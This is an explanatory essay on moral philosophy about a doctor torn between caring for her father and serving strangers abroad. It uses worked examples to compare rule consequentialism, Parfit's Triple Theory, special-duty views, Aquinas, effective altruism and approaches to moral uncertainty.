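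Michael Ridge would test rules at every level of acceptance, from nobody to everybody. Hooker and Fletcher, in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, compare this with Hooker's test at a single high level, especially for rules about doing good for others. Ridge's test would favour a rule such as "serve for a year, or longer if too few others come". With 90 doctors taking part, the extra clause would never apply, so Hooker's test gives little reason to include it.

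Hooker does include a rule that people should prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules. If untreated illness abroad counts as a disaster, this rule might require the doctor to leave her father and keep working until the illness is under control, and her duty would then hardly be limited. If it doesn't count, the rule doesn't help the patients. Hooker's cap on lifetime sacrifice avoids the first result but leaves some patients untreated.

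Another objection is that the rules would end up requiring the same choices as act consequentialism. Whenever leaving a parent would do more good, society could seemingly improve the rule by adding an exception. With enough exceptions, "look after your parents" becomes "look after your parents unless you could do more good elsewhere". Hooker can answer that people couldn't learn such complicated rules, and that parents couldn't rely on children who followed them.

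Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, sets out the resulting dilemma that the theory either collapses into act consequentialism or seems to be inconsistent. If the point of the rules is to do the most good, it is odd to obey one when breaking it would do more. Hooker replies that his theory doesn't start from a commitment to doing the most good. He defends it on the grounds that it fits our considered moral judgements and gives them an impartial justification. This removes the inconsistency, but it also removes much of what attracts people to consequentialism. Philippa Foot thought this was why rule utilitarianism was an unsatisfactory way of reconciling utilitarianism with common opinion.

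### Parfit's mountain

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that rule consequentialists, Kantians and contractualists are climbing the same mountain on different sides. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit combined all three views in his Triple Theory, on which an act is wrong just when it breaks a principle that would make things go best, that belongs to the only set everyone could rationally choose, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

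His argument from Kant to rule consequentialism, which McNaughton and Rawling outline, runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. (This is Parfit's revision of Kant's test.)
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best.
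4. Nobody has personal reasons that decisively outweigh these impartial ones.
5. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

Parfit brings in contractualism by arguing that any rival principles would burden someone so heavily that this person could reasonably reject those principles. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) repeats that both Kant's formula and Scanlon's need revising before they support rule consequentialism.

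The Triple Theory therefore leads to the same verdict as rule consequentialism, and the doctor is probably permitted to take any of the three jobs, subject to conditions. The theory adds the claim that Kantians and contractualists should agree with this verdict.

The fourth step is crucial for her because the best principles might require some people to leave their parents, and a daughter seems to have strong reasons not to choose such principles. Parfit replies that these principles would apply to everyone, now and in the future, so choosing them could save vast numbers of people. He also thinks people often have sufficient reason either to favour those close to them or to do what is impartially best.

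McNaughton and Rawling find a tension here. The doctor's love for her father can help justify what she does on a particular occasion, but it can't outweigh the impartial reasons when she chooses principles. Her reasons could therefore favour staying while the principles required her to leave. Parfit can reply that the wrongness of staying gives her a further reason to go. But the strangers' need is part of what made staying wrong, so this reply seems to count it twice.

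### Wolf, Scanlon and Herman

Susan Wolf argues in "Hiking the Range", one of the replies published with Parfit's book, that each of the three traditions contains an important insight, and that forcing them into one theory would lose some of what they get right. Philip Kitcher, in his review "The Lure of the Peak", agrees that there may be no single theory that unites them, and thinks Parfit answered Wolf much too briefly. If Wolf is right, the doctor's two claims could both be genuine even if no single principle explains them.

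Scanlon called his reply "How I Am Not a Kantian". In *What We Owe Each Other*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he denies both that every rational person must accept Kant's test and that reasons get their authority from what we can will.

He also disagrees with Parfit about whether to add different people's objections together. Scanlon's original theory compares objections one person at a time, and Parfit thinks he should give this up. Suppose the programme would help 60 strangers by 2 units each. The father, who stands to lose 10, has a stronger objection to his daughter's leaving than any one of them has to her staying. If it would instead help six strangers by 20 units each, each of them has a stronger objection than he does. The total benefit to the strangers is 120 in both cases, so a theory that adds benefits together would rank them equally. Unless Scanlon accepts Parfit's revision, the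 contractualist and the rule consequentialist could choose different principles.

In her reply, "A Mismatch of Methods", Barbara Herman objects that Parfit misunderstands what Kant was doing. Kant tested the principle on which a person acts, while Parfit asks which principles it would be best for everyone to accept. McNaughton and Rawling make the related point that Kantians hold there are no practical reasons independent of the rational will, but Parfit's argument starts from such reasons. They conclude that even if his version of Kantianism agrees with rule consequentialism, this doesn't show that a genuine Kantian would.

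This is a serious problem for Parfit, because he hoped that agreement between rival theories would be evidence that they were right. Agreement is much weaker evidence if he first had to change the theories to get it.

The Triple Theory also leaves out act consequentialism, the theory on which the doctor should go abroad. Even if Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists all came to accept the same theory, a traditional utilitarian would still hold a different one.

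### Brink's separate spheres

Brink thinks special duties are a harder problem for consequentialists than constraints or permissions are. Consequentialists can often argue that a constraint or permission has no good justification. But Brink holds that the justification for special duties is at least as plausible as any consequentialists can offer for their own view, and that consequentialism can't account for these duties.

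His justification draws on Aristotle's account of friendship and on the idea that a person stays the same person over time through psychological continuity, such as lasting beliefs, memories and intentions. People who talk and think together for years also shape one another's minds. If the doctor has reason to care about her future self because of such connections, she has a similar reason to care about her father. Her connections with most of the townspeople are weaker, and those with most of her compatriots are weaker still.

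This explains why special duties differ in strength without requiring anyone to consent to them. But influence alone can't be enough, because a cruel father may shape his daughter's mind more than a kind one does. Brink would have to add that the relationship must involve mutual goodwill, as friendship does for Aristotle.

He also considers whether partial and impartial claims might belong in different parts of life, an idea he compares with Hegel's distinction between the family, civil society and the state. The doctor could favour her father at home and, as a citizen, support fair treatment for everyone. If governments used taxes to staff hospitals wherever the need was greatest, she could work at the clinic and meet the impartial claim by voting and paying her taxes. Until governments do this, the division is of limited use to her, because her choice of job determines both how much time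 she can spend with her father and which patients go without a doctor.

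## How can a person decide when the claims still conflict?

During the German occupation of France, a student asked the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre for advice. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother, who lived alone with him, had no other comfort. He wanted to avenge his brother by joining the Free French forces in England, but he knew that his mother would despair if he left.

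In Sartre's (1946) story, a student must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the soldiers fighting for him. Staying was sure to help one person. Leaving might help a whole nation, or it might end in a Spanish camp or an office job filling in forms. Sartre thought no doctrine could settle the choice. The Christian rule is to love one's neighbour, but the mother and the soldiers are both neighbours. Kant's rule is to treat others as ends and never only as means, but the student risked treating the soldiers as means if he stayed and his mother as one if he left.

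Sartre's student decided to trust his feelings and stay with his mother if he loved her enough. Sartre objected that the student could find out whether he loved her enough only by staying. Even choosing an adviser would partly settle the question, because a priest in the resistance and a priest who collaborated would give different advice. Sartre's own advice was "You are free, therefore choose".

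Sartre shows that two very general principles don't decide the case, but other considerations might. The student could have asked how many volunteers got through Spain, or whether a relative could move in with his mother. If his choice alone gave one option its value, either option would have done, and it is hard to see why he would have agonised. He seems to have thought that both claims existed before he chose. Sartre is more convincing about the final decision, since the student might have known all the facts and still not known what to do.

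### Do the duties really clash?

In *Do Associative Duties Really Not Matter?*, Seth Lazar distinguishes three views of how special and general duties relate. The first is that they never conflict, because people can always fulfil both. The second is that they can conflict, but general duties always take priority. Lazar calls both views compatibilist. He cautiously defends the third, incompatibilism, which holds that the duties can conflict and that the special duty sometimes takes priority.

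Niko Kolodny has argued that loyalty to a friend need not conflict with equality when people share resources. Suppose A has 8 units, and B, C and D have none. A owes his friend B an equal share and gives him 4. But A and B also have a general duty to make everyone equal, so they each give away 2, one to C and the other to D. All four end up with 2, so C and D have as much as they would if A had owed B nothing special.

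Lazar replies that B might be a child, who has no such duty, and that people receive much from those close to them that they can't pass on. The doctor's father could send strangers some of the money she gave him, but he couldn't give them the afternoons she spent with him.

The view that general duties always outweigh special ones often rests on the idea that special duties are added to duties people already have. Lazar answers that people are born into families as well as into humanity. An earlier duty also doesn't always outweigh a later one. If it did, duties to parents would always come before duties to children.

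One counterexample would refute both compatibilist views, so Lazar looks for one. In one case, a father has a teenage son who needs constant care, which leaves him little time to campaign for institutions that would protect the world's poor. In another, a mother could pay for help for her addicted daughter by taking extra work and hiding the income from the tax office. Lazar thinks neither parent's duty is obvious. He also thinks a father's duty to keep his child from starving would probably override his duty to respect other people's property. This last case is weaker evidence, because a stranger might also be justified in taking food for a starving child. But the first two are hard to explain if general duties always take priority.

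### Meeting a minimum first

One way to decide is to meet special duties up to a minimum and then do the most good with whatever is left. This adds a duty to the floor version of nested partiality, so the doctor can no longer choose freely once her father has enough. She must go abroad if he needs nothing from her choice of job, and take the ministry post if he needs up to 3 units.

Thomas Aquinas considered a similar choice, between supporting one's parents and joining a religious order. In *Whether one ought to be withdrawn from entering religion*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that children may not join if their parents have no other fitting means of support. If the parents can manage without them, the children may join even against their parents' orders.

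In *Of Piety*, Aquinas rejects the excuse that God will look after parents whom their children abandon. He thinks that relying on God when human help is at hand "would be to tempt God". But he defends the apostles James and John, who left their father to follow Jesus, because they thought their father could find another livelihood.

On this test, the doctor could leave even if her father were very ill, provided that someone else could look after him properly. She would have less freedom if she had a small child. Aquinas thinks that caring for children is part of being a parent, whereas children have to support their parents only when the parents are in need.

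Aquinas's rule leaves people free to join an order or not. Effective altruists usually want to do more with what remains. GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013), a post by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes the aim as doing as much good as possible "with each dollar and each hour that we have". Taken literally, that would leave no time for a family. But in *Excited altruism*, which GiveWell published later that month, Karnofsky says he isn't willing to give up everything else he values. He wants to be fully engaged when he works for others.

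Karnofsky has also said that he tries to do well by ordinary standards of generosity and ethics, and adds his own, more debatable aims on top. He wouldn't steal money for GiveWell's top charities, or skip an important family event to save time for work. His minimum also includes doing something for strangers. *Holden Karnofsky*, a collection of his quotations, includes his explanation of his 2016 donations. He tries to be ethical by many standards, "not all of which are consequentialist", so he gave part of his money to proven ways of helping the less fortunate instead of saving it all for more speculative projects.

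Richard Yetter Chappell also thinks people can do a great deal for strangers without being utilitarians. In *Beneficentrism* (2021), he defines beneficentrism as the view that "promoting the general welfare is deeply important". Someone who holds it can also accept constraints, partiality and permissions. He cites giving 10% of one's income to the most effective charities as one easy way to do enormous good, and the doctor could do this while still working at the clinic.

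However, Chappell would dislike a rule that focused on the minimum, because he thinks talk of obligations and permissions encourages people to aim for that when they should care about what is important. His warning applies to both claims on the doctor, since she could do the least she owes her father and feel nothing for him, or give the least she owes strangers and forget about them. But caring about both doesn't tell her how to divide her time, and people who agree with Chappell about constraints may still divide it differently. *In defence of moral laxity* (Lele, 2024) describes misgivings about beneficentrism and argues for a fairly strong partiality instead.

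### Who sets the minimum?

A small change in the minimum can have large effects. The rule requires the doctor to choose the ministry if her father needs 3 units, but the clinic if he needs 4. Choosing the clinic gives him 7 more units than choosing the ministry would, and gives everyone else 40 fewer.

A father can't be the only judge of the minimum time his daughter owes him, because a lonely parent could ask for all of it. She has her own reasons to set the minimum low if she wants to leave, or high if she wants to stay. Custom is a poor guide too, since Sidgwick found no agreement about how far grown children must defer to their parents when choosing a profession. People may also, by custom, expect far more of daughters than of sons.

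Aquinas's criterion is better because other people can check it. The doctor could ask her father's nurse and relatives what he needs and who else could provide it, preferably before she compares the jobs. She could also imagine that her brother had the offer abroad and she was the one left at home. If she would then expect him to visit twice a year, she should expect at least that of herself.

This rule doesn't remove all disagreement. Aquinas says parents must have *fitting* support, and people can disagree about whether a good nursing home is fitting for a man who wants to die in his own bed. The rule also doesn't determine when a minimum should give way to a much larger benefit to strangers.

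### Doing it later, or letting someone else do it

The doctor may be able to meet both claims if she can meet them at different times. The plan considered earlier, in which she spends a fifth of her career at the clinic and the rest abroad, does 110 units of good, compared with 120 if she leaves now, so the loss is small even by utilitarian standards.

However, people often put down roots. If *q* is the probability that she really does leave, and she otherwise stays at the clinic for life, the plan's expected good is:

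110*q* + 30(1 − *q*)

If she has an even chance of leaving, the plan would do 70 units of good on average. If the chance is below about 41%, the plan would do less good than taking the ministry post now. She could make leaving more likely by agreeing a starting date with the programme, or by telling friends who would hold her to it.

A person can't postpone a claim that will be gone when she returns to it. Sartre's student couldn't look after his mother for ten years and then join the war. If a young doctor stays home to care for her father, she may miss her only chance at a specialist training post, and an epidemic may be over before she is free. Other patients may need her later, but she can't help those who died while she was at home. If she goes abroad first, her father may die before she returns. If only one claim can wait, she has a good reason to meet the other first, but if neither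 can, timing doesn't help her decide.

Her father's illness may also have no predictable end. If she plans to stay for two years and he lives for fifteen, she will have to ask every year whether to leave, and leaving may feel more like abandonment each time. She should probably decide in advance what would count as enough care.

Other people can share the care. Aquinas discusses a disciple whom Jesus told not to go home to bury his father. On one reading, the father was still alive and the disciple wanted to support him until he died, but other relatives had a duty to look after him. The doctor might be in a similar position if she has a sister in town. But each sister could reason this way and leave their father to the other, so the doctor needs to know that her sister will look after him, not just that she could.

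The sister may have a complaint of her own. If she always has to stay because her job does less good, she bears most of the burden of the doctor's career. The doctor could pay for a carer at weekends, or come home for a month each year so that her sister can go away.

Paid care can change the choice even for someone with strong partiality. Suppose a carer would give the father 7 units if the doctor took either job away from home, but would add nothing to what the doctor does for him if she took the clinic job. With weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, the ministry's score rises from 150 to 220 and the programme's from 120 to 190, while the clinic stays at 160 and falls from first place to last. The two raised scores leave out the carer's wages, and they would be lower if the father missed his daughter's company most.

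### Acting on how confident one is

The doctor might have no sister, no money for a carer and no way to wait. She might also be unsure whether the impartial view or nested partiality is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people should treat doubts about morality much as they treat doubts about facts.

They give the example of Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She doesn't know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which kind of doubt she has before deciding what to eat.

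If a person simply follows the theory they think most likely, their choice can depend on how they count theories. Suppose the doctor is 40% confident in the impartial view and 60% confident in weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, which favour the clinic. She then realises that she can't tell whether her father's weight should be 9, 10 or 11, so she splits the 60% equally among the three. All three favour the clinic, but the impartial view is now the most likely single theory, so she would have to go abroad.

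She could avoid this by choosing the job that is most likely to be right, but she would then ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's solution is to maximise "expected choiceworthiness". Each theory scores the options by how strong the reasons for them are. The person multiplies each score by their confidence in the theory and adds up the results. If *p* is the doctor's confidence in the impartial view, the expected score of a job is:

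*p* × impartial score + (1 − *p*) × partial score

The impartial scores for the clinic, ministry and programme are 30, 63 and 120, and the partial ones are 160, 150 and 120.

| Confidence in the impartial view | Clinic | Ministry | Programme abroad | Best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82 | 97.8 | 120 | Programme abroad |
| 30% | 121 | 123.9 | 120 | Ministry |
| 10% | 147 | 141.3 | 120 | Clinic |

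The programme is best whenever her confidence in the impartial view is above about 34%. She could therefore think nested partiality nearly twice as likely to be right and still have to go abroad, because the programme beats the clinic by 90 units on the impartial view, while the clinic beats the programme by only 40 on the partial one.

The ministry scores highest when confidence is between about 23% and 34%, although neither theory ranks it first. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend such compromises with the example of Rebecca, who can't decide whether a good life consists of pleasure or self-realization. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of secluded study, or a life with one cocktail fewer than the first and one morning of contemplation fewer than the second. Almost anyone would advise the third. The ministry is a much worse compromise because, by impartial standards, it does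 only about half as much good as the programme. At 30% confidence, it scores less than 3 units higher than the clinic.

### Can the two scales be compared?

The calculation works only if a unit means the same thing on both theories' scales. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a machine-learning paper, points out that if one theory used "utils" and another "micro-utils", the second would get far too much weight. It adds that utilitarianism and deontology may be fundamentally incomparable.

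In the table above, a unit for a stranger counts as 1 on both scales. That makes sense if nested partiality means that the doctor owes strangers the usual amount and her father more. But someone could instead count her father's unit as 1 on both scales and take nested partiality to mean that she owes everyone else less. Her partial weights would then be 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the jobs' partial scores would be 16, 15 and 12, in the same order and proportions as before.

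Another method gives the theories equal influence by setting each one's worst job at 0 and its best at 1. The next table applies all three methods, with her confidence in the impartial view still at 30%.

| What the two scales have in common | Clinic | Ministry | Programme abroad | Best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a unit for a stranger | 121 | 123.9 | 120 | Ministry |
| The value of a unit for her father | 20.2 | 29.4 | 44.4 | Programme abroad |
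| The gap between the worst and best jobs | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 | Clinic |

The doctor's moral beliefs and her confidence in them are the same in every row, but the recommended job is different in each. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend following one's favourite theory, are sceptical that people can compare theories in this way. Some deontologists would go further and deny that a duty to a parent is a quantity at all.

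MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that such comparisons are often meaningful, and that even when they aren't, there is a principled way to put theories on one scale. Rebecca's case supports them, because people can see that a single cocktail matters less than a life's self-realization. But her case is extreme enough that a very rough comparison is sufficient, while the doctor needs a precise one and has no obvious way to make it.

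*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) makes a different criticism of the method, that an unlikely theory can determine the decision if it makes the stakes high enough. Suppose the doctor is 99% confident in the impartial view, but thinks there is a 1% chance that leaving a sick parent is a wrong worth 20,000 units. That chance takes 200 units off the programme's expected score and leaves it below zero, so under this method she must stay at home because of a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. The paper proposes methods that avoid this by combining theories the way economists combine the welfare of different people.

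The method is still useful as a check. If the doctor tries several reasonable scales and levels of confidence and the same job comes out best each time, she can be fairly sure of it. If the answer keeps changing, the theories don't settle the choice, and she has to make it herself, like Sartre's student.

### What she owes the people she doesn't choose

Whichever job the doctor takes, she will fail to do something she had a reason to do. When one duty overrides another, there is what Lazar calls "a genuine moral loss". But he thinks the person who loses has no complaint all things considered, because they weren't entitled to what the stronger duty ruled out. If he is correct, and the doctor was right to leave, she doesn't owe her father compensation for a wrong.

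She could still owe him an explanation, and showing him a table of expected scores would probably not help. If she tells him about the offer before she accepts it, he can do more than forgive her. He can say what he is afraid of, and she may learn that he needs more or less than she thought.

She also owes him whatever help she can still give. Aquinas says that someone who has already taken religious vows should not leave the cloister to support their parents, but must do what they can for them from inside it. A doctor abroad can do much more for a parent than a medieval monk could.

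Regret is appropriate too, even if she chose well. A daughter who felt nothing as she left her father would seem not to have understood what she was giving up. But regret doesn't mean she should feel guilty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think a person who has honestly tried to work out what is right, and has avoided the more serious risk of wrongdoing, isn't to blame if they turn out to be mistaken.

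If she stays at home, the strangers abroad lose. She can't explain her choice to them, because she will never know whom she would have helped, but she can still help them. The programme would achieve 420 units with her and 300 with the next candidate, a loss of 120. If she persuaded a friend to apply who would achieve 380, the loss would fall to 40, and she could reduce it further by donating part of her salary.
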